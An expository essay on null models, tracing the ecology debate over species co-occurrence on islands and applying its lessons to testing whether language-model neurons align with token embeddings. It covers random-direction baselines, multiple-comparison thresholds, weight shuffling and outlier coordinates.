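The 90 arrangements also show an error in the 1979 analysis. Connor and Simberloff treated two matrices as the same if relabelling species or islands turned one into the other, and they gave each class of matrices equal weight. Here there are two classes, one for each score, so the chance of scoring 2.67 would be a half. If named species settle independently on named islands, all 90 arrangements are equally likely and the chance is a fifth.

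Stone and Roberts then reanalysed the birds of Vanuatu, 56 species on 28 islands, for which Connor and Simberloff had reported a very close match to chance (P between 0.90 and 0.95). They kept all three original constraints. The real matrix scored 9.53, while 1,000 random matrices averaged 9.13 and none scored above 9.41. The conclusion changed mainly because the test statistic changed. Connor and Simberloff had counted how many pairs of species share no island, one island, two islands and so on, and used a chi-square test to compare these counts with those from random matrices. That test wrongly assumes that the counts are independent.

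The birds of Vanuatu share slightly fewer islands than the null model predicts. The difference between 9.53 and 9.13 is only about 4%, although it is almost six standard deviations of the random scores.

### The same finches, opposite results

Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2013), in *Monte Carlo null models in ecology*, tested a matrix of 17 finch species on 19 islands of the West Indies, with 55 presences. One species lives on 17 of the islands, another on 12, and ten live on a single island each. The researchers compared the matrix's checkerboard score of 3.8 with the scores of 10,000 random matrices from each of three null models.

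| Null model | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score | Position of the observed 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full permutation of all cells | 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.9 | Below every draw |
| Species totals fixed | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | Above nearly all draws |
| Species and island totals fixed | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | Above every draw |

Under full permutation, the finches share more islands than expected, as if they attracted one another or preferred the same places. With both sets of totals fixed, they share fewer than expected, as one would expect if they competed. Ferkingstad and colleagues estimate the p-value at zero in both cases, or 1/10,001 if one counts the real data as a draw.

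The reason for the reversal becomes clear from the expected score. If two species settle independently on n islands and keep their totals, the expected number of checkerboard units is

r_i (n − r_i) × r_j (n − r_j) / [n(n − 1)].

With 19 islands, this gives 6.7 for two species that live on three islands each, but only 0.95 for two species that live on one island each. Full permutation spreads the 55 presences evenly, so each species gets about three islands and the average score is 6.8. In the real matrix, 45 of the 136 pairs consist of two single-island species, which can form at most one unit. Averaging the formula over all 136 pairs gives 2.9, the same as the simulation. The drop from 6.8 to 2.9 is therefore due entirely to differences in how many islands each species occupies, not to whether species avoid each other.

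Ferkingstad and colleagues reject full permutation because it does not account for some species being much more common than others. They prefer to fix only the species totals, which gives p = 0.0004. They think the island totals look consistent with chance, and that fixing them as well leaves too little freedom to rearrange the matrix. Other analysts of the same finches prefer to fix both, because islands differ in size and can support different numbers of species. The choice hardly matters for this matrix, since both null models indicate segregation.

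The uniform guess that Geva and colleagues used as a baseline for neurons has the same weakness, because it treats all words as equally common.

### Nine null models and four statistics

Gotelli (2000), in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, compared nine null models. Each model either fixes the species totals exactly, uses them as probabilities, or ignores them and gives all species equal chances. It treats the island totals in one of the same three ways. Gotelli applied all nine models to the same finch data, which have a score of 3.79 before rounding.

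He also measured how often each null model gives a false positive. He built random matrices from the finch totals in four ways, 100 matrices per way, and tested every one. His test had a 5% threshold in each tail, so a sound method should find a significant pattern in about 10% of the matrices.

| Species totals | Island totals | Mean random score for the finches | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
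| Equal chances | Equal chances | 7.21 | 76% |
| Equal chances | As probabilities | 6.57 | 73% |
| Equal chances | Fixed | 7.30 | 77% |
| As probabilities | Equal chances | 5.74 | 73% |
| As probabilities | As probabilities | 5.11 | 56% |
| As probabilities | Fixed | 5.76 | 76% |
| Fixed | Equal chances | 2.93 | 8% |
| Fixed | As probabilities | 2.52 | 27% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 2.75 | 10% |

The finches score above the random mean only in the three models that fix the species totals. Using the totals as probabilities is a poor substitute for fixing them, probably because the algorithm often assigns a common species to an island it already occupies and then draws again, so rare species end up with more islands than they really have.

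The false-positive rates depend on what counts as random. In three of the four kinds of test matrix, each species kept its number of islands, while in the fourth the presences were scattered over the whole matrix. Full permutation should give the correct 10% on the scattered matrices. If it gave nearly 100% on the other three kinds, the average would be about 77%, close to the 76% in the table. So full permutation correctly rejects the idea that all species are equally common, and the error is to interpret that rejection as evidence about competition.

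To measure false negatives, Gotelli began with an artificial matrix in which half the species occupied one half of the islands and the other half occupied the rest. He then moved presences within each row and repeated the tests. With all totals fixed, the checkerboard score remained significant until he had randomised about half of the cells. He takes this as evidence that fixed totals don't prevent researchers from detecting a pattern. However, every species lived on ten of the 20 islands throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about competition that makes one species rare, which is where the Narcissus effect is strongest.

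Changing the statistic can reverse a result even when the null model stays the same. Under full permutation, the finches' checkerboard score is far lower than competition predicts. But 91 pairs of finch species never occur together, significantly more than the average of 71 in the random matrices, as competition predicts. Both results come from the same rare species, which seldom occur together but form few checkerboard units. With all totals fixed, the random average rises to 89 and the number of pairs that never occur together is no longer significant (p = 0.24), while the checkerboard score is significantly high.

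Another statistic, the variance ratio, compares the variance of the island totals with the sum of the variances of the individual species. It depends only on the row and column totals, so if the null model fixes both, every random matrix has the same ratio as the real one and the test can never give a significant result. Before using a null model, researchers should therefore check whether the features it preserves already determine their statistic.

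Gotelli recommends fixing both sets of totals for lists of species on islands, and fixing only the species totals for samples from similar sites. He tested the second case on ants from 25 traps in a Virginia field. None of his four statistics was significant when he fixed the species totals and treated all traps as equally likely. When he instead made each trap's probability proportional to its total, so that empty traps stayed empty, the checkerboard score became significant (p = 0.007). He advises running several related null models to find out which assumption produces a result, but concedes that this may tempt researchers to search for the answer they want.

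### When the sampling algorithm changes the result

Researchers who use the same null model can still reach different conclusions if they sample it differently. In 1998 Sanderson and colleagues reanalyzed the Vanuatu bird data with the knight's tour algorithm, which starts with an empty matrix and fills one cell at a time. If no remaining cell would fit the row and column totals, it removes the last entry and tries again. Their statistic used the squared number of islands that each pair of species shares, and its value for the real matrix was 148.85. Roberts and Stone had earlier obtained a random average of 147.10 by swapping entries and called the difference significant. The knight's tour gave an average of 150.47, and Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the earlier result was wrong.

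Only Roberts and Stone had kept the range of islands on which each species could settle, but this small difference in constraints explains only part of the disagreement between the two analyses. Without this constraint, swapping still gives an average of 147.84 and p = 0.004. A version of the knight's tour that checks a limited number of random cells before it backtracks gives 147.90 and p = 0.006. If it checks every cell before backtracking, the average rises to 149.81 and p becomes 0.95. All three versions keep the same totals and differ only in how they search for matrices.

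A small example shows how a search can be biased. A 3-by-3 matrix whose row and column totals are both 1, 2, 1 has five possible arrangements, and a fair algorithm would produce each 20% of the time. One arrangement has an empty centre, and the other four have a 1 there. The exhaustive knight's tour picks the first cell to fill at random from all nine, and picking the centre or a corner rules out the arrangement with the empty centre. That arrangement therefore appears only 14.8% of the time, and each of the others 21.3%.

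Swapping is also biased if one records a matrix after every successful swap. A single swap can turn the empty-centre arrangement into any of the other four, but can turn each of those into only three others. In a long series, each arrangement appears in proportion to the number of others one swap away, which gives 4/16 = 25% for the empty centre and 3/16 = 18.75% for each of the rest. To correct this, one can pick two rows and two columns at random and, if no swap is possible there, record the current matrix again. Moves in either direction between two matrices are then equally likely, so all arrangements appear equally often in the long run.

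The bias of ordinary swapping seems to be small for the Vanuatu matrix, which allows 14,676 different swaps at the start. One check used 100 matrices with the same species totals as Vanuatu but with each species placed at random. Swapping gave a significant checkerboard score at the 5% level for five of them, the number expected by chance. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) still listed tests on artificial matrices with known amounts of pattern among the challenges for the field.

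### What the reversals left standing

Much of the early dispute rested on a few archipelagos. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species co-occurrence*, analysed 96 published matrices by swapping, with all totals fixed. They expressed each result as a standardised effect size,

(observed value − mean of the random values) / standard deviation of the random values.

The average was 2.63 for the checkerboard score, 1.25 for the number of pairs that never meet, and −0.63 for the number of different species combinations. All three differ significantly from zero in the direction Diamond predicted. The Narcissus effect can't explain this, since competition hidden in the totals would make the real matrices look more random. Gotelli and McCabe also reran the analysis with an unbiased version of the knight's tour and got similar results.

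Competition is only one possible cause of these patterns, though. Two bird species may live apart because one needs forest and the other grassland, or because they evolved on different islands. Gotelli and McCabe say that a matrix of presences and absences can't separate these explanations. Effect sizes also tended to be larger for larger matrices, which have more statistical power, so the average of 2.63 standard deviations doesn't measure how strongly species avoid each other.

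Zhang objects more broadly that ecologists have no true control group. In a drug trial, random assignment produces a control group that differs from the treated group only in the drug, apart from chance. Ecologists can't find an archipelago that differs from the real one only in the absence of competition, so they have to use a model instead. Zhang concludes that random colonisation deserves no special status as the hypothesis researchers must reject before accepting any other. On this view, a null model is still useful for challenging a researcher's intuition that a pattern is too striking to be chance. The original opponents were still exchanging papers about the Bismarck birds between 2013 and 2015.

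### Null models and neutral models

Random colonisation can mean a shuffle of the observed matrix, or a simulation of birds arriving, breeding and dying. In *Null versus neutral models*, Gotelli and McGill call the shuffle a null model. They distinguish it from a neutral model, which simulates a process that gives all individuals the same chances whatever their species. In the best-known neutral model, by Stephen Hubbell, individuals die and are replaced by local offspring or immigrants, and new species occasionally arise. Some species become common and others rare through chance alone.

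The constraints in a null model, such as row and column totals, come directly from the data. Hubbell's neutral model also requires the size of the local community, the migration rate, the size of the wider population that supplies migrants, and the rate at which new species form. Ecologists can rarely measure the last three, so they often choose values that fit the data, which makes the model harder to reject. Independent estimates can cause a different problem. When Robert Ricklefs estimated the size of the wider population for tropical trees and combined it with Hubbell's value for diversity, the model predicted that an average tree species would die out after only nine generations.

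The two kinds of model also differ in how they treat common and rare species. A shuffle with fixed species totals keeps one finch common and another rare without explaining why. A neutral model has to produce that inequality from chance events among equivalent individuals. If it fails, the species may differ in some way that matters, but they don't necessarily compete.

Evolutionary biologists can test neutral models more directly than ecologists can. Some DNA changes do not alter the resulting protein, so natural selection barely affects the rate at which they accumulate. Biologists measure this rate and compare it with the rate of changes that do alter the protein. Ecologists have no similar measurement of how chance alone affects a community. Researchers who train their own language models are better placed than either group, because they know the training procedure and can repeat it with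 one feature of the data removed.

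## How close does a random direction come to its nearest token?

The simplest null model for a neuron is the isotropic null, which replaces the neuron's weight vector with a random direction. It resembles full permutation in ecology, which treats all species as equally common, and researchers can reject it almost as easily with real data. But unlike most null models, it has probabilities that follow from formulas, so a researcher can obtain a p-value of one in a billion without drawing billions of random vectors.

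### One direction and one token

Let u be a token's vector and w a random direction, both scaled to length 1, so that their cosine is the dot product w · u. Because w favours no direction, one can rotate the space until u is (1, 0, …, 0), and the cosine is then simply the first coordinate of w. The squares of w's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

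1/√d,

which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 0.022 in Llama-3.2-1B (d = 2,048).

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution. In d dimensions, the cosine c between a random direction and a fixed one has density proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). The distribution of the angle is already close to normal in five dimensions. In GPT-2 small, about 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07 with any given token.

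### The nearest of many tokens

A neuron's nearest token is the best of V candidates, so its cosine will be much larger. To see how much, measure the cosine in standard deviations, z = c√d. A single token exceeds a large z with probability of about e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Multiplying by V gives the expected number of tokens beyond z, and the largest value will usually lie near the point where this number is 1. Taking logarithms gives

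z² = 2 ln V − ln(2πz²).

Without the last term, the largest cosine would be √(2 ln V / d). Substituting 2 ln V for z² in that term gives a better approximation:

largest cosine ≈ √( [2 ln V − ln(4π ln V)] / d ).

In GPT-2 small, V is 50,257 and ln V is 10.82. The simple formula gives √(21.65 / 768) = 0.168 and the corrected one gives √(16.74 / 768) = 0.148. The largest cosine actually averages 0.152. This is slightly above the corrected value because that formula gives the cosine that one token exceeds on average, and the largest cosine tends to be a little higher. *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, reports a similar overestimate from the simple formula. The largest of 130,067 independent normal values averages 4.44 standard deviations, while √(2 ln N) gives 4.85.

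Cai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for M, the largest cosine between any two of n random points in d dimensions. As n and d grow, with ln n growing no faster than √d, the quantity dM² − 4 ln n + ln ln n converges to a fixed distribution. The 4 replaces the 2 because n points form about n²/2 pairs. They also show that chance cosines can be large in low dimensions. Among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, for example, the highest cosine can reach about 0.6.

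| Search | Comparisons N | √(2 ln N / d) | With correction | Average largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one neuron | 50,257 | 0.168 | 0.148 | 0.152 |
| GPT-2 small, all 36,864 neurons | 1.85 billion | 0.236 | 0.220 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one neuron, either sign | 256,512 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.101 |

The last row uses absolute cosines, the safer measure for gated neurons, which doubles the number of comparisons from 128,256.

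### Thresholds for many comparisons

A random direction beats the average largest cosine nearly half the time, so a test needs a higher threshold. The Bonferroni threshold is the cosine that a single random pair exceeds with a probability of 0.05 / N. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, this gives:

| Search | Neuron-token pairs | 5% threshold for the absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
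| One neuron and one token, both chosen in advance | 1 | 0.043 |
| One neuron and all tokens | 128,256 | 0.112 |
| One layer and all tokens | 1.05 billion | 0.145 |
| All 16 layers and all tokens | 16.8 billion | 0.153 |

The first row applies only if the researcher names the token before looking at the weights. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats three standard deviations, or 0.108 in 768 dimensions, as significant. That threshold works for a single pair of vectors, but a random direction would pass it with about 130 of GPT-2's tokens. Other interpretability methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests whether principal components from each layer of a BERT model with random weights correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05, but they aren't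 expected to survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

Correcting for a larger search raises the threshold only a little, because the threshold grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Searching the whole layer takes 8,192 times as many comparisons as searching one neuron, but the threshold is less than a third higher. If the researcher also tests the gate and input weights, the layer's threshold rises from 0.145 to 0.148. So when it is unclear how many comparisons someone made, assuming the larger number is safest.

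The thresholds of 0.112 and 0.145 don't apply to raw dot products, such as the 0.312 that *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* (2025) reports for "coming". However, the ratio between two scores of the same neuron doesn't depend on the length of its weights. Under the isotropic null, a neuron's fifth-highest score should be about 10% below its highest. For three neurons that the paper gives as examples of unrelated top tokens, the drop is 7%, 11% and 15%. For the neurons that match "coming", "St" and "det", it is 28%, 24% and 22%. A random direction would show a drop of 22% or more in only one or two of every hundred cases, so these three neurons stand out, although differences in the lengths of the token vectors could also contribute to their larger drops.

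### False positives and false discoveries

The Bonferroni thresholds control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole search. This control suits a claim about one neuron that a researcher found by searching a layer, but it is stricter than necessary for a catalogue of hundreds of neurons, where a few false positives do little harm.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the expected share of false positives among the reported results instead. To apply their method to a layer of m neurons, one first computes a p-value for each neuron's best token. One then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most

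0.05 × k / m,

and reports the first k neurons. Suppose 500 of 8,192 neurons qualify. The p-value cutoff is then 0.05 × 500 / 8,192 ≈ 0.003, which corresponds to an absolute cosine of 0.123 instead of 0.145. On average, no more than 5% of the neurons in such a list, here about 25, would be there by chance. If no neuron is truly aligned, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, so the method still protects against finding patterns in pure noise.

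*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) points out that the original guarantee assumes independent tests. Under the isotropic null, p-values for different neurons are independent because each neuron gets its own random direction, but p-values for different tokens on the same neuron are not, because similar tokens have similar cosines with it. Computing one p-value per neuron is therefore better than computing one per neuron-token pair.

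Efron also illustrates the idea by counting. In a study of 6,033 genes, 17 had test values in a narrow range where 2.68 would be expected by chance, so about a sixth of the 17 were probably false discoveries. The same calculation shows how a claim about a layer can be well supported even when claims about its individual neurons are not. If one tests every neuron in the Llama layer at its individual threshold of 0.112, about 410 will pass by chance, with a standard deviation of 20. If 600 pass, the excess is more than nine standard deviations. That is very strong evidence that the layer differs from random directions, but about two thirds of the 600 could still have passed by chance.

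### Significance and effect size

A significant cosine can still be small. Any unit vector w can be split into a part along the token's direction u and a part along some direction r at right angles to it:

w = c u + √(1 − c²) r.

The token's direction accounts for a share c² of the squared length of w. A cosine of 0.15 is close to the threshold for all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, but it corresponds to only 2% of the squared length. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, describes a cosine of 0.1 as meaning that one vector explains 10% of the other, but the share of squared length is 1%.

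In larger models, weaker alignments can be statistically significant because thresholds shrink in proportion to 1/√d. With the same vocabulary but 8,192 dimensions, the threshold for one neuron falls from 0.112 to 0.056, or 0.3% of the squared length. A fixed cutoff avoids this. For example, the 0.5 cutoff that Gerstner and Schütze use for input and output weights corresponds to 25% of the squared length in any model.

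A neuron can have a large effect on a token even when the token accounts for a small share of the squared length, because the effect also depends on the length of the neuron's output weights and on how strongly it fires. The shares of different tokens also overlap. For a random direction in GPT-2 small, they add up to about 6,500% on average (50,257 / 768 ≈ 65), because there are far more tokens than dimensions.

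A sum of token vectors can also reach a high cosine much more easily than a single token vector can. If token vectors are isotropic and equally long, the sum of the 10 tokens nearest to a random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.40 with that direction, and the sum of the nearest 60 has a cosine of about 0.68. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* reports a cosine of 0.69 between a neuron and a sum of word embeddings, which is therefore remarkable only if the sum contains far fewer than 60 words.

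### What random vectors look like on inspection

Researchers often rely on the meaning of a neuron's top tokens instead of a threshold. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks checked how often random vectors produce meaningful lists. He drew vectors from a normal distribution in the 1,280-dimensional embedding space of GPT-2-large and listed the ten tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each. One list began "characterized", "Stra", "Ire", "sent", and another contained "Columb", "1900", "female" and "lvl". But a third contained "determines", "distinguishes", "emphasizes", "consists", "operates" and "encompasses", all third-person singular verbs. Marks estimated that perhaps 20% of random vectors give a list with several related tokens, as the third did.

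If that rough estimate is right, replacing all 184,320 neurons of GPT-2-large with random vectors would still leave about 37,000 lists that look meaningful. Someone who looked at 20 of the lists would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that looks meaningful. A few striking examples are therefore almost no evidence that neurons align with concepts. The proportion of meaningful lists can be evidence, but at least eight in a random sample of 20 would have to look meaningful for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Blind annotation matters here too, because the 20% depends on how readily the annotator sees a connection.

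Related tokens appear together among a random direction's nearest tokens because their vectors are close to each other. Suppose a random direction's nearest token in GPT-2 small is 4.2 standard deviations out. A token that has a cosine of 0.7 with that token will be 0.7 × 4.2 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations out on average. It has about a 20% chance of making the top ten, which starts at about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.02% (10 in 50,257) for an arbitrary token.

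*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) compared real neurons with random vectors. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of a vector's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, they linked 37% of the tokens to a concept for real neurons and 16% for ten random vectors. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The difference was larger for semantic concepts in GPT-2, at 25% against 4%. Tokens clearly fit a pattern more often for real neurons, but only about 2.3 times as often, so a token that fits is weak evidence about any one neuron. The random vectors had the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, which makes the baseline somewhat stricter than the isotropic null.

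When people inspect texts instead of tokens, the difference between neurons and random directions can disappear. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed annotators the ten sentences that scored highest along a direction in BERT's final layer. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and for 20 of 25 individual coordinates (80%), which the paper calls neurons. They both found one for 14% of sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Comparing the coordinates only with random sentences would have made them look special, even though annotators found patterns about as often for random directions. The key-value study of neurons' top triggers did not include a comparison with random directions.

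### Assumptions that real embeddings break

The calculations of the average largest cosine treat token embeddings as independent random directions, which they aren't. Luisto found a mean cosine of 0.27 between pairs of token embeddings in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of 0.054. Isotropic embeddings would give 0 and 0.036. Embeddings in more recent models share less of a common direction but still form clusters. *LLaCO* reports a mean cosine of only 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour is 0.34, about five times what independent random vectors would give.

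For a neuron that is a random direction, these departures make the thresholds too strict. The Bonferroni correction counts every token as a separate chance of a match, but similar tokens provide fewer independent chances. If GPT-2's token embeddings share one common component and are otherwise nearly independent, the average cosine between a random direction and its nearest token falls from 0.152 to about 0.13.

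The more serious problem is that real neurons don't point in all directions equally. Suppose a GPT-2 neuron has a cosine of 0.3 with the tokens' common component and is otherwise random. Its average cosine with a token is about 0.16, and its cosine with the nearest token is about 0.28. That exceeds 0.234, the 5% threshold for a search of all neurons and tokens in the model, even though the neuron has no special relation to any token. Cai and colleagues propose testing for isotropy with the smallest angle in a set of vectors. In a five-dimensional simulation, this test rejected isotropy in 99% of samples whose vectors spread mostly along one line. A high cosine may therefore reflect anisotropy, or a hub token that lies near many neurons, rather than a match between a particular neuron and token.

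Token vectors also differ in length. In GPT-2 small, Luisto reports an average length of 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.44. This variation doesn't affect cosines, but in a ranking by dot product the formulas above underestimate how far the top score will stand out.

One remedy is to build the unequal spread into the random draws, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does when it compares attention heads. The paper gives a baseline of 0.1427 for purely random matrices, then computes a second baseline by reshaping the random matrices according to how the residual stream varies on real data. No formula exists for the second baseline, so the paper estimates it by simulation.

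For large numbers of tests, Efron also suggests estimating the null distribution from the data themselves. In a comparison of 3,748 California high schools, the standard normal distribution predicted by theory clearly did not fit the bulk of the test values. Efron warns in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* that even a seemingly negligible error in the estimated null can change the results substantially. For neurons, an estimated null would include any bias in direction that the whole layer shares. But Efron assumes that at least 90% of the cases have no real effect. If most neurons in a layer were truly aligned with tokens, the estimate would treat their alignment as chance.

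## What does shuffling the weights test?

A random direction shares only its dimension with a trained neuron, so many researchers shuffle the trained weights instead. The null model then contains the same numbers as the real layer. But "shuffled weights" can mean at least four different operations, and a neuron can look highly significant under one and ordinary under another.

### Four ways to shuffle a layer

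A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per residual-stream coordinate. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with weights (9, 1, 2) and (8, 2, −1), and a token has the embedding (7, −1, 1). All three vectors are large in the first coordinate. The table shows one possible result of each operation.

| Operation | Resulting neurons | Cosines with the token |
|---|---|---|
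| None | (9, 1, 2) and (8, 2, −1) | 0.97 and 0.89 |
| Shuffle the entries within each neuron | (1, 9, 2) and (2, −1, 8) | 0.00 and 0.39 |
| Shuffle each coordinate across neurons | (8, 1, −1) and (9, 2, 2) | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| Shuffle the whole matrix | (2, 8, −1) and (1, 2, 9) | 0.08 and 0.21 |
| Relabel the neurons | (8, 2, −1) and (9, 1, 2) | 0.89 and 0.97 |

The operations differ in what they keep and destroy:

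- Shuffling within a neuron keeps its set of values and therefore its length. It destroys the link between values and coordinates.
- Shuffling across neurons keeps the set of values that each coordinate takes in the layer, and with it the layer's average neuron. It destroys the combinations of values within neurons and usually changes their lengths.
- Shuffling the whole matrix keeps only the set of all values. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) defines it as flattening the matrix into one list, permuting the list and restoring the original shape.
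- Relabelling keeps every neuron intact and changes only the order of the rows.

Relabelling the neurons can't test whether they are close to token embeddings. Every relabelling gives the same number of close neurons as the real layer, so the p-value is always 1. Relabelling is useful only if the neurons are paired with something else, as when Oh and colleagues reassigned output weights to input weights.

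Shuffling within a neuron is closer to the isotropic null than it may seem. If w and u have length 1, the average cosine over all shuffles of w is

(sum of w's coordinates) × (sum of u's coordinates) / d.

If both sums are zero, the average is zero and the standard deviation is exactly 1/√(d − 1), whatever the individual values are. In GPT-2 small that is 0.036, the same as for random directions. The shuffle therefore usually leads to nearly the same thresholds as random directions, but it takes more computation.

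When neurons differ in length, shuffling across neurons may produce a neuron whose length comes mostly from a few coordinates of very long neurons. If the test statistic is a cosine, scaling every neuron to length 1 before shuffling avoids this.

### How an outlier coordinate creates a false finding

An outlier coordinate is a residual-stream coordinate with unusually large values across many vectors. Suppose one coordinate holds 10% of the squared length of both a neuron and a token embedding. After scaling both vectors to length 1, its absolute value in each is √0.10 ≈ 0.316. This coordinate alone adds 0.316 × 0.316 ≈ 0.10 to the cosine if the signs agree, and subtracts 0.10 if they differ. In GPT-2 small, 0.10 is almost three standard deviations of the cosine with a random direction.

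Suppose every token embedding and every neuron in a layer has this coordinate with the same sign, and they are otherwise random. The cosine between a neuron and its nearest token would average about 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.24. About half of the neurons would pass the model-wide 5% threshold of 0.234, although no neuron has a special relation to any token.

Shuffling within a neuron almost always moves its large value to another coordinate, where the tokens have ordinary values. The average cosine with the nearest token then falls to about 0.14. Only one shuffle in 768 returns the large value to its original coordinate, so a test with 999 shuffles gives a p-value of about 0.002. Shuffling across neurons keeps the large values in their original coordinate, and the average stays at about 0.24, so the real neurons no longer stand out from the shuffled ones.

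The outlier must be present in both vectors to have much effect. If the coordinate holds 10% of the neuron's squared length but only an average share of the token's, it contributes about 0.316 × 0.036 ≈ 0.01 to the cosine similarity. Centring the token embeddings removes the problem if all tokens have the same value in that coordinate, but not if, for example, the value is high for common words and low for rare ones.

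Shuffling across neurons fails when outlier coordinates occur together. Suppose 5% of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, about 154, have large values in both of two outlier coordinates, and the rest have large values in neither. After shuffling, only about 8 neurons will have large values in both. If the tokens share both coordinates, the 154 real neurons gain 0.20 in cosine, while most shuffled neurons with a large value gain only 0.10. The real layer would seem unusually well aligned with token embeddings even though its neurons match all tokens equally well.

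The same thing happens when neurons share a direction that is spread over many coordinates. This matters for gated neurons, whose input and output weights have arbitrary signs. If half of these neurons point partly towards the average token embedding and half point partly away from it, shuffling across neurons mixes the signs and removes this alignment. The real neurons will then have larger absolute cosines than the shuffled ones.

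### Outlier coordinates in current models

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers first noticed very large activations when they caused errors in models stored at low numerical precision. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In middle layers with large activations, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance.

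Massive activations also occur in newer architectures. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds them in models that replace part of the usual attention mechanism, usually in one coordinate or a small, stable set of coordinates. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, *Less is MoE* (2026) finds outliers 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the classic ones, which were about 10,000 times the average.

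Outlier coordinates also seem hard to prevent through model design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. Training still produced the usual outlier in a fixed coordinate inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger.

These are all measurements of activations, but a cosine between a neuron and a token depends on weights. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured the attention weights of 11 models. They flagged a coordinate as an outlier if the length of its weight vector was more than four standard deviations above the average for that matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 was an outlier in the attention output matrices of all 32 layers, and coordinate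 2533 was an outlier in the query matrices of every layer. In LLaMA-3-8B, 164 of the 4,096 coordinates were outliers in at least three layers for some type of attention matrix.

MLP weights and token embeddings may have different outliers, so each needs its own check. The four-standard-deviation cutoff is also much lower than the 10% in the example above, which is about 410 times a coordinate's average share of the squared length in 4,096 dimensions. But ten coordinates with 1% each have the same effect as one with 10% if their signs agree.

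Preparing the weights can create outliers too. Suppose the coordinates of a neuron in GPT-2 small are about equal in size, but the LayerNorm gain is ten times as large for one coordinate as for the others. Folding in the gain raises that coordinate's share of the neuron's squared length from 0.13% to about 12%. One should therefore look for outliers after preparing the weights.

### Shuffling to find learned structure

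Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, shuffled whole weight matrices to help separate what a layer had learned from what looked random. For a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, they computed the eigenvalues of

X = WᵀW / N.

Each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the rows along one direction. If the entries of a large matrix are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the eigenvalues will lie between

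σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

This range is called the bulk, and eigenvalues well above it are called spikes. In one 512 × 512 layer of an image classifier, all eigenvalues were below about 3.2 before training. After training, several were above the bulk, and the largest was about 7.2.

Shuffling shows where the edge of the bulk lies for a finite matrix with the same entries. Martin and Mahoney recommend at least 100 shuffles. They note that shuffling slightly overestimates the variance of the bulk, because it spreads the squared weight of the spikes over all entries. This is a mild form of the Narcissus effect from ecology. The method is much harder to apply to larger networks such as AlexNet, whose eigenvalues have a long tail with no clear gap between bulk and spikes.

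The shuffle can also show whether unusual eigenvalues come from the arrangement of the weights or from their sizes. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) gives an example in which the real matrix's eigenvalues have a very long tail but the shuffled matrix's fit the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the tail must come from the arrangement.

Other matrices still have outlying eigenvalues after shuffling. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, trained a small image classifier until its test accuracy had risen and then fallen. Its shuffled layers had 38 outlying eigenvalues on average. Subtracting each layer's mean weight left 36, and setting an equal number of the largest weights to zero left 23. They also found such outliers in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so a matrix of normally distributed numbers can't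 always replace a shuffled one.

How closely transformer weights fit the Marchenko–Pastur law depends on the type of matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tested this in BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices deviated strongly from the law, while attention output matrices stayed close to it. In one MLP matrix of BERT, weight directions outside the bulk had cosines above 0.5 with the main directions of variation in the layer's input. The best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.12.

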